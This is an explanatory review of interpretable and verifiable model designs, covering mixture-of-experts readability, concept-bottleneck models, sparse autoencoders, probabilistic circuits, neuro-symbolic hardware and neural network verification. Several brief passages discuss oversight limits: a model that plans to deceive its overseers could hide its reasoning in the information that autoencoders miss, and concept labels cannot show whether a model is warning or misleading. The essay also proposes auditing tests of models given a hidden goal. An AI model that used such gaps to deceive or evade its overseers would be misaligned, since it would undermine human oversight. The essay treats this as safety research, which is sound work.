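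The same sparsity may also reduce superposition, the packing of many concepts into too few neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this on toy networks that compressed 100 input signals into 20 internal numbers and then reconstructed them. The dense network packed several signals into each number. Dividing the same 20 numbers among more experts (4, 10 or 20) reduced the packing. The dense network reconstructed its input slightly better, because packing let it store more signals, but the gap shrank as the number of experts rose.

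*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) looked for the same effect in 12 real language models. It measured how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code. If one neuron is enough, the model has a neuron that a person could label. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly as good as 64, while dense models did much worse with one. OLMoE, which uses 1 billion parameters per token, had cleaner neurons than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth of its experts for each token, had cleaner neurons than Mixtral, which runs a quarter.

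Part of the gap may come from the test, though, which favours mixtures of experts in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best expert from any layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to choose from, while a dense model has only one candidate per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens.

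The team also had a language model write a label for each of several hundred experts. Most experts seemed to do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, instead of covering a whole subject like biology.

### Experts designed to be readable

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) took the idea much further, with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet builds each expert from two halves. Each half has 512 versions, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible pairs.

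Hardware shaped Monet's design. Different tokens need different pairs of expert halves, and grouping tokens by expert is impractical with so many experts. So Monet runs all the halves for every token, as dense matrix multiplications, and gives most of the results a weight of zero. It also estimates a cut-off score for choosing experts, because sorting the scores is slow on accelerators. Monet therefore fits the hardware well, but it gives up the computational savings that make ordinary mixtures of experts attractive.

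The team trained models of 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The better of two versions averaged 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points below slightly smaller dense models on eight benchmarks. Many experts respond to a recognisable theme, and switching off groups of them removes knowledge of a subject or language with little effect on the rest. But a label can overstate what an expert has learned. The examples for one expert labelled "chemical compounds" include sulphur dioxide but also "Formula F2", which seems to be the name of a test recipe, so the expert may simply respond to letters followed by numbers.

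*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes MoE-X, which has only 8 experts per layer, 2 of which run for each token. It changes the standard design in two ways. A neuron outputs exactly zero when its input is negative, which cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 out of 4,096. The router also gives priority to experts that are likely to have few active neurons, which it estimates from their weights with little computation.

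To test readability, the team trained small models to predict the next character in written records of chess games. Chess is useful because the true position of the pieces is always known. In the table, coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together reveal the position. All the models use the same number of parameters per token.

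| Design | Loss (lower is better) | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dense transformer | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Softmax linear units | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet (the more readable version) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The ordinary mixture of experts, which Google designed for efficiency, was more readable than two designs meant to be readable. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts can't specialise independently because they share halves with one another. MoE-X came first, but its own developers ran the test, so other teams should repeat it. The weak results for the earlier designs suggest that a model designed to be readable won't necessarily be so.

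MoE-X also lost little performance on ordinary text. Compared with matching standard mixture-of-experts models, perplexity was 6 per cent worse for the small version and 4 per cent better for the medium version, which has 555 million active parameters. These models are far too small to show whether the result would hold in a leading system.

Combinations of sparse experts could also have meanings that the individual experts don't. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, an essay on extending Monet, gives the example of two units that mean "dog" and "cat" separately but "bird" together. Someone who labelled the units one at a time would miss the "bird" meaning. The essay's design allows up to 12 experts per layer for each token, and its author agrees that they could combine like this. The author has so far trained only models with under a billion parameters.

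### Simpler layers and learned curves

Other designs keep the dense transformer but change the function applied to its neurons. Anthropic's softmax linear units, from 2022, multiply each neuron's value by its share of the layer's total after exponentiation, so that strong neurons suppress weak ones. In Anthropic's tests, people could interpret more of the neurons, with little loss in performance. But Anthropic also found signs that the change made some concepts easier to read by hiding others more deeply. The poor chess scores are consistent with that, although they come from one small model.

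Bilinear layers make the weights themselves easier to analyse. An ordinary feed-forward layer contains a curved function that rules out a simple formula for the output. A bilinear layer has no such function:

*g*(*x*) = (*Wx*) ⊙ (*Vx*)

Here *W* and *V* are grids of weights and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Suppose one entry of *Wx* is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and the matching entry of *Vx* is *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. The output is *x*<sub>1</sub>² − *x*<sub>2</sub>², so we can see from the weights alone that it compares the sizes of the two inputs. In general, each output is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, with a fixed coefficient for each pair.

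With 4,096 inputs, there are about 8.4 million pairs for each output, too many to read one by one. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues therefore put the coefficients in a matrix and extracted its eigenvectors, the independent patterns of input that the output responds to. They found that a few patterns often accounted for much of a layer's behaviour in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), reports that adding noise during training and penalising large weights made the patterns easier to interpret.

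Bilinear layers fit GPUs at least as well as the layers they would replace. Most current models already use a gated layer that multiplies two matrix products together, and a bilinear layer just omits the activation function. Pearce and colleagues describe its performance as competitive. So hardware can't explain why leading developers haven't switched. A better explanation is that the method makes single layers interpretable but not whole models. Each layer can double the degree of the polynomial that relates outputs to inputs, so ten bilinear layers in a row could involve products of 1,024 inputs, even before counting attention.

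By contrast, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) have a reputation for being readable but slow. An ordinary network multiplies each input by a weight, while a KAN passes it through a learned curve, with a separate curve for every connection. People can plot these curves and sometimes replace them with familiar functions such as a sine or a square, which turns a small network into a formula.

Poor hardware fit only partly explains the slowness. Suppose each curve is a weighted sum of eight fixed bumps. A program can compute every bump's height for each input, then combine the heights in one dense matrix multiplication, which suits a GPU. But the layer has eight weights per connection, so it needs eight times as many multiplications as an ordinary layer of the same width. With the usual smooth curves, only four bumps are above zero for any input. A program could skip the other four, but which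 four varies with the input, so the multiplication would no longer be dense.

A KAN could still be the better choice if it needed far fewer connections than an ordinary network. Runpeng Yu and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving both kinds of network equal numbers of parameters or operations. Ordinary networks generally did better in vision, language and audio, and KANs did better only at representing mathematical formulas. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, which found that KANs become computationally demanding, unstable to train and less accurate than ordinary networks as models or inputs grow. A better chip would therefore make KANs faster but not competitive at language. Their readability has also been shown mainly in small scientific problems.

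### Concept-bottleneck language models

A concept-bottleneck model makes its predictions from concepts named by people. An early version for images might first decide whether a bird has a yellow breast or a hooked beak, then name the species from those answers alone. This makes the last step readable, but the model loses any information its concepts leave out, so later versions add a side channel for everything else. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen et al., 2024) applied the approach to language. Its models matched and sometimes beat ordinary ones at classifying text, and users could steer the text they generated by adjusting concepts.

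The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, a text diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains how the company built it. A labelling program first marked over a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 concepts. Between the transformer and the output layer, Guide Labs then added a module that splits the transformer's final internal state into three parts:

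final state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts come from the labelled list. The unknown concepts, about three times as many, are directions the model learns on its own. The residual is whatever the concepts don't capture. The score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from these three parts, with at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts active at once. When a user asked about putting all their savings into one stock, the concepts behind part of the answer included "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Risk and Danger".

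The module suits accelerators because it consists mostly of dense matrix multiplications. It accounts for about 4 per cent of both the parameters and the arithmetic, and that share would fall below 1 per cent in a much larger model with the same list of concepts. Labelling the training text takes extra work, but a developer could reuse the labels for many models.

It is harder to tell how much the module reduces performance. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, average between 48.2 and 67.3. Some of the gap may be unrelated to interpretability, because the other models had more compute and the text for Steerling-8B's main training run contained little mathematics or code. A badly chosen schedule for hiding tokens also damaged the model's general knowledge during that run, but Guide Labs restored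 that knowledge with further training.

The company also trained much smaller models with and without the module, and concludes that the module's penalty is small and doesn't grow with scale. That is encouraging, but these runs don't give a reliable operations ratio. The module held most of the parameters in the smallest models, which handicapped them and made the concept models appear to improve unusually fast as they grew. Steerling-8B also took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and Guide Labs did not train an 8-billion-parameter version without concepts for comparison.

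The more serious limitation is that little of the model becomes readable. The module shows which concepts contributed to the choice of a word, but the transformer below it, with about 96 per cent of the parameters, sets how active each concept is and remains as opaque as any other transformer. The concepts are also mostly topics. An overseer could learn that "Risk and Danger" influenced an answer without learning whether the model was warning the user or misleading them. Known and unknown concepts together account for 88 per cent of the contributions to the output, but the unknown ones have no names until somebody interprets them. Guide Labs tried removing the residual, which supplies the rest, but kept it because the model became noticeably less capable without it.

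Concept labels can also be misleading. A model can learn to use the exact strength of a concept to carry unrelated information, which is called concept leakage. Guide Labs tried to prevent this by often replacing the model's concept values with the correct labels during the main training run. Labels aren't available when people use the model, so Guide Labs then phased out the substitution, which weakened the protection. A critic in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* worries that training concepts to match labels may make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions. The concepts do affect the output, because the sum is exact, but that doesn't prove that each concept matches its label.

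Steering directly tests whether the labels work. In the model from the main run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the team pushed them. After special training, steering scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of how far the text expressed the concept and how well it read. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before that training, so the built-in concepts had no clear advantage over prompting as a way to control the model.

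### Sparse autoencoders

Most interpretability researchers have instead built tools for the transformers that developers already use. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's signals into readable features in three steps:

1. It multiplies the layer's output by a large matrix to get a score for each of perhaps a million possible features.
2. It keeps the few highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
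3. It multiplies those scores by a second matrix to reconstruct the original output.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at text that activates it.

Each training step for a sparse autoencoder takes five large matrix multiplications, two to process the data and three to work out how the weights should change. The first has to score every feature, but the other four involve only the few features that are active. Standard GPU software would still multiply by the zeros for all the inactive features, and the active features change from token to token. Kernels that skip the zeros can reduce the arithmetic up to about fivefold. In 2024 Leo Gao's team at OpenAI wrote such kernels and trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Handling scattered zeros was practical here because the autoencoder is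 a research tool and doesn't have to run for every customer.

Even so, the method takes a lot of computation. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with about a million features on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each layer outputs 2,048 numbers per token, so one autoencoder has about 4.3 billion weights, more than the whole model uses for a token. Covering all 48 layers would take about 200 billion weights.

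Their results also show how far experts can be interpreted. The output of a mixture-of-experts layer is a weighted sum, so the team could calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to each feature. Between 57 and 62 per cent of the features had a single dominant expert. The labels for one expert's features were mostly about Java, and another's were about web pages. But the figures for the middle layer imply that the average expert dominates roughly 9,000 features, so "the Java expert" is a useful heading, but an overseer can't tell from it what the expert computes.

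Autoencoders miss part of what a model does. When Park and colleagues replaced the internal signals of Google's Gemma 2 2B with autoencoder reconstructions, its average benchmark score fell from 57.1 to 47.3 with one set of autoencoders and to 33.7 with another. Users aren't affected, because the autoencoder normally runs alongside the model without replacing its signals, but the drop means that the reconstructions leave out information the model needs. A model that planned to deceive its overseers might do so using that missing information.

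### Why developers have not adopted these designs

Lower performance is a fairly weak explanation for why companies haven't adopted these models. The measured loss was about one or two percentage points for Monet and close to zero for MoE-X, whereas weight-sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. A company competing for the top benchmark scores might still refuse to give up one point, and it can't know whether the loss would stay small at larger scales, because the largest of these models has 8 billion parameters. But a company that badly wanted an interpretable model could afford to train a larger one and measure the loss.

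Tools for interpreting ordinary models probably reduced the motivation to develop interpretable architectures. A sparse autoencoder works on a finished model, so a laboratory can inspect its best system without retraining it or risking a large training run on an unproven design. If the tool fails, the laboratory loses only what it spent on the tool. An interpretable architecture has to be better than an ordinary model with the best available tools. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of ordinary neurons are already fairly sparse, which makes that harder.

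Weak demand for interpretability also seems important. Mixtures of experts spread through the industry because they save computation, and whatever interpretability they have was a side effect. Monet, which gives up that saving to get many more experts, did not spread. One pair of designs proves little, but this is what we would expect if buyers pay for speed and capability and very few pay for interpretability.

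The lack of a proven safety benefit may matter most, because it would weaken demand even among developers who care about safety. Researchers tested these designs on whether neurons match concepts, whether a chess position can be recovered and whether labels fit the text. These tests don't show that an overseer would catch a model that was lying or sabotaging its work. To test that, researchers could train an ordinary model and an interpretable one to the same performance, give both the same hidden goal, and compare how often auditors find it with equal time and compute. If auditors found it much more often in the interpretable model, a one-point penalty would be easy to justify. Without such a result, a developer who chooses the ordinary model isn't obviously giving up any safety.

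## Probabilistic circuits and logic programs

Probabilistic circuits and logic programs offer guarantees about their answers, whereas weight-sparse transformers and mixtures of readable experts only make a model's parts easier to understand. A circuit calculates exact probabilities under the model it has learned, and a logic program reaches its conclusions through rules that people can check. Both made poor use of GPUs for years, but several teams have recently made them much faster, so we can now compare them with neural networks when hardware is less of a handicap.

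### Exact probabilities from sums and products

*Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) describes a probabilistic circuit as a graph with three kinds of node. An input node gives the probability of each value of a single variable. A product node multiplies the probabilities of different variables, treating them as independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of several alternatives.

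For example, a tiny circuit could describe rain and umbrellas as a mixture of two kinds of day (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of day | Weight | Chance of rain | Chance that Ann carries an umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Settled | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each kind of day has a product node, and a sum node combines the two. The probability of both rain and an umbrella is

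0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.23

To get the probability of an umbrella whatever the weather, we set both rain inputs to 1 and run the circuit again:

0.3 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.38

So if Ann is carrying an umbrella, the probability of rain is 0.23 / 0.38, or about 61 per cent.

Setting unknown inputs to 1 works in a circuit of any size, as long as the branches below each product node involve different variables and the branches below each sum node involve the same variables. One pass through the circuit then accounts for every combination of the unknown variables. An ordinary language model gives an exact probability for the next token, but finding the probability that the tenth token from now is "no" requires adding up the probabilities for every possible run of nine tokens in between. In practice, people estimate it from samples.

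This ability can help control a language model. GeLaTo and Ctrl-G pair a language model with a hidden Markov model, a simple circuit in which a hidden state at each position sets the probabilities of the current token and the next state. If the text has to include a certain word, the circuit calculates the probability, for each candidate token, that the finished text will include that word. The system multiplies this by the language model's probability for the token. A token that makes the requirement impossible to meet gets a probability of zero, so the finished text always includes the word.

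Exact answers don't make a circuit readable. The largest text circuit discussed below has 524,288 hidden states, and nobody has named them.

### Rules applied to a network's output

A neuro-symbolic system uses a neural network to turn raw data into facts, then applies explicit rules to those facts. Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues (2025), in *Lobster*, illustrate this with Pathfinder, a task in which the system has to decide whether a dashed line connects two dots in a picture. The network divides the picture into cells and estimates how likely it is that a dash joins each pair of neighbouring cells. The program then applies two rules:

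- There is a path from *x* to *y* if an edge joins them, or if there is a path from *x* to some cell *z* and an edge from *z* to *y*.
- The dots are connected if there is a path from one to the other.

Suppose the dots are in cells 0 and 2, and the network assigns probability 0.97 to an edge from 0 to 1 and 0.90 to an edge from 1 to 2. The first rule derives a path from 0 to 1 with probability 0.97, then extends it to cell 2 with probability 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873. The second rule derives that the dots are connected, with the same probability. Anyone who doubts the answer can check those two edges against the picture.

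The rules also pass error signals back to the network, so the network can learn to find edges from pictures labelled only "connected" or "not connected". This system got 87.4 per cent of pictures right, against 71.4 per cent for a purely neural one. On a harder version, it got 89.5 per cent right and the purely neural system got 49.8 per cent.

Another approach turns the rules into a circuit in advance, as *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) explains. A compiler rearranges a logical formula so that the alternatives in every "or" exclude one another and the parts of every "and" share no variables. It then replaces "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication. The network supplies the input probabilities, and the circuit returns the exact probability that the formula is true. The rearrangement can take extremely long, but it is only needed once.

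### Why these programs leave a GPU idle

*REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) profiled six neuro-symbolic systems and measured how well their main operations used the hardware. The table shows three of those operations, with figures as percentages of the maximum.

| Operation | Compute throughput | Data already in the nearest cache | Off-chip memory bandwidth in use | Threads active in each group |
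|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 96.8 | 88.5 | 39.8 | 96.3 |
| Probabilities with unknown variables | 35.0 | 42.4 | 60.8 | 59.3 |
| Logic | 14.7 | 37.0 | 70.3 | 54.0 |

The last column reflects how a GPU runs its threads, in groups of 32 called warps. All the threads in a warp must execute the same instruction at the same time. If a rule sends some threads down one branch and the rest down another, the warp runs the branches one after the other, and the threads that aren't on the current branch wait.

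The other losses come from memory access. A GPU reads memory fastest when neighbouring threads read numbers stored next to each other, but the inputs to a node in an irregular graph may be scattered across memory. The GPU also does very little arithmetic with each number it fetches.

Irregular graphs are only part of the problem. In the systems that *CogSys* (2025) examines, two regular operations on long vectors take up 80 per cent of the symbolic running time. Like a dot product, both do little arithmetic for each byte of data they move. *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) likewise found that memory limits the symbolic parts of such systems, while arithmetic speed limits the neural parts.

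We can estimate utilisation ratios from two of these profiles. In AlphaGeometry, Google's geometry prover, the symbolic part did 19.3 per cent of the operations but took 63.8 per cent of the time, so the neural part ran its operations about seven times as fast. For another system, NVSA, *NSFlow* (2025) cites 19 per cent of the operations and 87 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of nearly 30. But these ratios include the effects of poor software. *CogSys* attributes half of the total latency to moving data for the symbolic part, mostly from the main processor to the GPU.

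### Regrouping the work into blocks

Programmers have sped up all these methods in much the same way. They find calculations that don't depend on one another, group them into batches, and accept a little wasted work to keep the batches uniform.

Liu and colleagues timed a circuit with about 150 million connections. Its sum layers took more than 50 times as long as its product layers, although they should have needed only 5.6 times as many memory reads. Most product nodes fed 256 sum nodes, and the program kept reloading the same values. Their system, PyJuice, divides the nodes into blocks of, for example, 32. One part of the GPU calculates 32 sum nodes together, so it loads each input once instead of 32 times. When PyJuice processes many training examples at once, this calculation becomes a small dense matrix multiplication that the tensor cores can do. Some blocks have fewer inputs than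 others, so PyJuice groups blocks with similar numbers of inputs and fills the gaps with dummy nodes of probability zero.

This works less well when the connections are scattered. PyJuice's lead over an older system shrank once the team removed more than 90 per cent of a circuit's connections. Circuits compiled from logic are far sparser, and the largest in Maene and colleagues' tests had fewer than one in a million of the possible connections.

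KLay therefore groups nodes into layers instead of dense blocks. It adds pass-through nodes so that every connection joins neighbouring layers. It also keeps two lists that record which value each connection reads and which node it feeds. The GPU can then gather all the values for a layer in one operation and add or multiply them in another.

Lobster does something similar for logic programs. It stores facts in long columns and turns the rules into a series of branch-free table operations, so neighbouring threads do the same work on neighbouring data.

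| Task | Older software | New software | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pass for a hidden Markov model with 520 million connections | 2,131 s | 10.1 s (PyJuice) | 211× |
| Training pass for an image circuit with 633 million connections | 143 s | 24.9 s (PyJuice) | 6× |
| Training step for a circuit that finds routes on Warcraft game maps | 18.9 s | 0.0016 s (KLay) | about 12,000× |
| Full training on Pathfinder | 41 hours | 32 hours (Lobster) | 1.3× |

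The Pathfinder gain is small because much of the running time goes to the neural network, which Lobster doesn't change. Across eight applications, Lobster averaged 5.3 times the speed of Scallop, an earlier system that ran its rules on ordinary processors.

On the Warcraft task, the older program took 11.5 seconds on an ordinary processor and longer on a GPU. KLay took 0.019 seconds on the ordinary processor, about 600 times faster, and ran another 12 times faster on the GPU. Most of the apparent hardware penalty therefore came from unsuitable software. Maene and colleagues cite Hooker's hardware lottery as their reason for the work. Engineers who had built special chips for such circuits had concluded that the circuits were too sparse for GPUs, but KLay's results showed that they were wrong.

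### Chips designed for irregular graphs

Wan and colleagues designed a small coprocessor, also called REASON, to sit beside a GPU's processing blocks. Its arithmetic units form trees. For a probabilistic circuit, each unit adds or multiplies two values from the units below it. For logic, the top of the tree broadcasts a decision such as "*x*<sub>1</sub> is false", and the units at the bottom check many rules at once and send their conclusions back up. While REASON applies the rules to one batch of data, the GPU can run the neural network on the next.

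In simulations, the design was on average 12 times as fast as a desktop GPU, the RTX A6000, and 51 times as fast as a small GPU for robots and other devices. It would occupy 6 square millimetres and use about 2 watts. Compared with Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, it was only 1.6 times faster but 268 times more energy-efficient. A battery-powered robot might therefore benefit greatly from such a chip, while a data centre would gain little speed. *NSFlow* and *CogSys* propose other hardware for neuro-symbolic systems, and *NSFlow* uses reprogrammable chips.

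### How far circuits still trail neural networks

Faster software let researchers build much larger circuits. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) also reduces the arithmetic. A dense layer with *h* hidden states needs *h*² operations per token. The paper replaces it with two steps that each multiply many small dense blocks and together need about 2*h*<sup>3/2</sup> operations. Its largest text circuit has 16 times as many hidden states as the largest dense one but does fewer operations per token.

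The next table compares the results with those of the best neural model in each test. Lower scores are better throughout. The neural text scores are upper bounds, so the real gaps may be wider.

| Data | Earlier circuit | New circuit | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| text8, one letter at a time (bits per letter) | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.47 |
| One Billion Word, in tokens (perplexity) | 321 | 190 | 40 |
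| Small ImageNet pictures (bits per colour value) | 5.08 | 4.62 | 3.72 |

The new circuit nearly matches the neural diffusion models on text split into letters, but not on text split into tokens. A perplexity of 190 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 190 equally likely tokens. The comparison leaves out ordinary transformers.

We can't calculate an operations ratio for tokens or pictures, because no circuit has reached the neural model's score. More computation doesn't seem likely to be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that dense image circuits stop improving quickly as they grow, and *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) reports that larger circuits often become harder to train while their gains level off. Liu and colleagues saw both the benefit of speed and its limits. An earlier team had scored 4.82 bits on small ImageNet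 pictures with one type of circuit. With PyJuice, Liu's team could train for longer and try more settings, and a medium-sized circuit scored 4.36. A circuit four times as large scored 4.33. (The team simplified the colours, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table.)

*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two limits unrelated to hardware. One is how a circuit makes predictions. It averages a fixed set of distributions, one for each hidden state, so it can never give a token a higher probability than the highest it gets from any of them. A transformer adds up scores and then exponentiates them, so it can easily give one token a high probability. A small hidden Markov model given this kind of output roughly matched a two-layer transformer on a small text dataset, though not on a larger one. But the change seems to sacrifice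 the circuit's main advantage, exact answers about any variable, because those require sums and products throughout.

Most circuits are also limited because they fix in advance which variables they combine first. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two artificial tasks, copying nearby tokens and copying distant ones. A circuit's error was about 3.15 when its layout suited the task, close to the transformer's 3.02, and about 6.3 when it didn't. Ordinary language requires connecting both nearby and distant tokens. The team proved that circuits free to mix layouts can compactly represent some functions that fixed ones cannot. But mixing layouts barely helped on real text, and nobody yet knows how to train such circuits well. The limit may matter less for real language than the copying tasks suggest, since transformers with a fixed layout did almost as well on real text as ordinary transformers.

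So limited expressive power and weak learning methods probably account for most of the remaining gap, and circuits would still trail on a chip that suited them perfectly. Hardware may have contributed indirectly. Zhang's team trained its image circuits on patches of 8 by 8 pixels to save computing, so the circuits can't use the rest of the picture. Slow software also made large experiments impractical for years, and those experiments might have led to better learning methods.

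Logic programs have a different problem, which is that compiled circuits can grow very quickly as the task gets larger. For a standard test in which a system adds two handwritten numbers, KLay's circuit has 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) acknowledges that circuit size grows exponentially with the formula in the worst case, and that approximations can weaken the guarantees. People also still have to supply the rules, as they did for the expert systems of the 1980s. A faster chip would do little about either problem, and on the Warcraft task the symbolic part is no longer the slower one. KLay's circuit takes 1.6 milliseconds per training step there, and the neural network takes 2.8.

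### What the guarantees cover

A circuit's answers are exact only for the model it encodes, and that model may be inaccurate. If unsettled days are really twice as common as the umbrella circuit assumes, the circuit will still return 61 per cent. Likewise, the circuit with a perplexity of 190 gives exact answers from a poor model of English.

Correct rules can still give wrong answers if the network supplying their inputs makes errors. The two Pathfinder rules are correct, but the system gets about one picture in eight wrong, probably in most cases because the network misjudges the edges. A probability of 0.97 is only the network's own estimate. The training labels cover whole pictures, so an "edge" in the program need not match a dash in the picture, and an overseer would have to check that separately.

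Some systems, though not KLay, give up exactness to gain speed. Suppose the dots in the earlier example had a second possible route, with a probability of 0.42. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one exists is 1 − (0.127 × 0.58), or about 0.93. In its usual mode, Lobster keeps only the most likely proof of each conclusion, so it would return 0.873. Biberstein and colleagues find this good enough for most applications, but someone relying on the probability for safety would need to know that it is approximate.

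Circuits may be most useful to safety as components of neural systems, where they don't have to model language well on their own. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) builds one into a text diffusion model, a type of model that can write mismatched phrases like "dark sunset" because it picks tokens independently. GeLaTo and Ctrl-G can guarantee that a text contains a required word, even though a far more capable neural network does most of the writing. The guarantee covers only requirements that people can state precisely. Speed is also still a problem. Wan and colleagues report that Ctrl-G takes more than five minutes per task on a desktop GPU.

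## Neural networks built to be formally verified

A probabilistic circuit calculates exact answers from a model that may be wrong, whereas a verifier proves that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. Verifiers work on ordinary networks, so in principle a developer can keep the design that suits the chips and still get a proof. But proofs become much harder to find as networks grow, so some researchers have built networks that are easier to verify.

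### Proof by bounding and splitting

The most common property is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every picture whose pixels all differ by at most a small amount from those of a given picture. There are too many such pictures to test individually, so a verifier calculates with the whole set at once. A verifier is sound if every property it claims to prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true property.

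Take a tiny network that computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for an input *x* between −1 and 1. (ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers alone.) Interval arithmetic puts each term between 0 and 1, and therefore the sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1. The bound is too high because the calculation treats the two terms separately, although *x* and −*x* can't both be positive. Splitting the range at zero fixes this:

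- If *x* is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−*x*) is 0, so the sum is at most 1.
- If *x* is between −1 and 0, ReLU(*x*) is 0, so the sum is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, which proves that the maximum is 1. Linear bounds give the same result without splitting the inputs into cases. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is at most (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels *x* and leaves an upper bound of 1. In larger networks, linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals but seldom exact, so verifiers still have to split.

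GPUs are well suited to computing bounds on a network's outputs because the work comes down to matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer computes *Wx* + *b*, and its inputs lie within *r* of some central values *c*. The outputs then lie within |*W*|*r* of *Wc* + *b*, where |*W*| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. Computing these bounds takes two matrix multiplications, while running the layer normally takes one. Linear bounds also reduce to matrix multiplication. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, proved the robustness of a network with a million neurons and 34 layers in about 34.5 milliseconds.

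Splitting is less regular. Verifiers often split on a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, and *n* such neurons can produce up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases. The best neuron to split next depends on which cases the last bounds settled. Some verifiers also learn from contradictions, as general logic solvers do, and GPUs are bad at that kind of branching work. But a verifier can bound many open cases in one batch. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) took this approach and ran up to five times faster than the best earlier verifiers.

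### The complexity result and the 2026 competition

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known method for NP-complete problems takes exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast one exists. Verification is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logical puzzle. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 when the statement "*a* or *b* or not *c*" is false, and 0 otherwise. A network can check thousands of such statements at once, so proving something about its output can mean proving that the puzzle has no solution.

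*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in the original proof. It also shows that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases can take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). Restricting the weights this way therefore doesn't remove the worst-case hardness.

Worst cases may be rare in practice, though. Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines bounds computed on a GPU with splitting, and the top eight teams all chose a machine with a GPU. The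 table shows its results on some of the tasks.

| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising safety-related questions to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
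| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Verifying one property of these networks used to take anywhere from seconds to days, but several tools in a verification competition can now settle all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each. The competition also included 100 networks built from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, and the verifier α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

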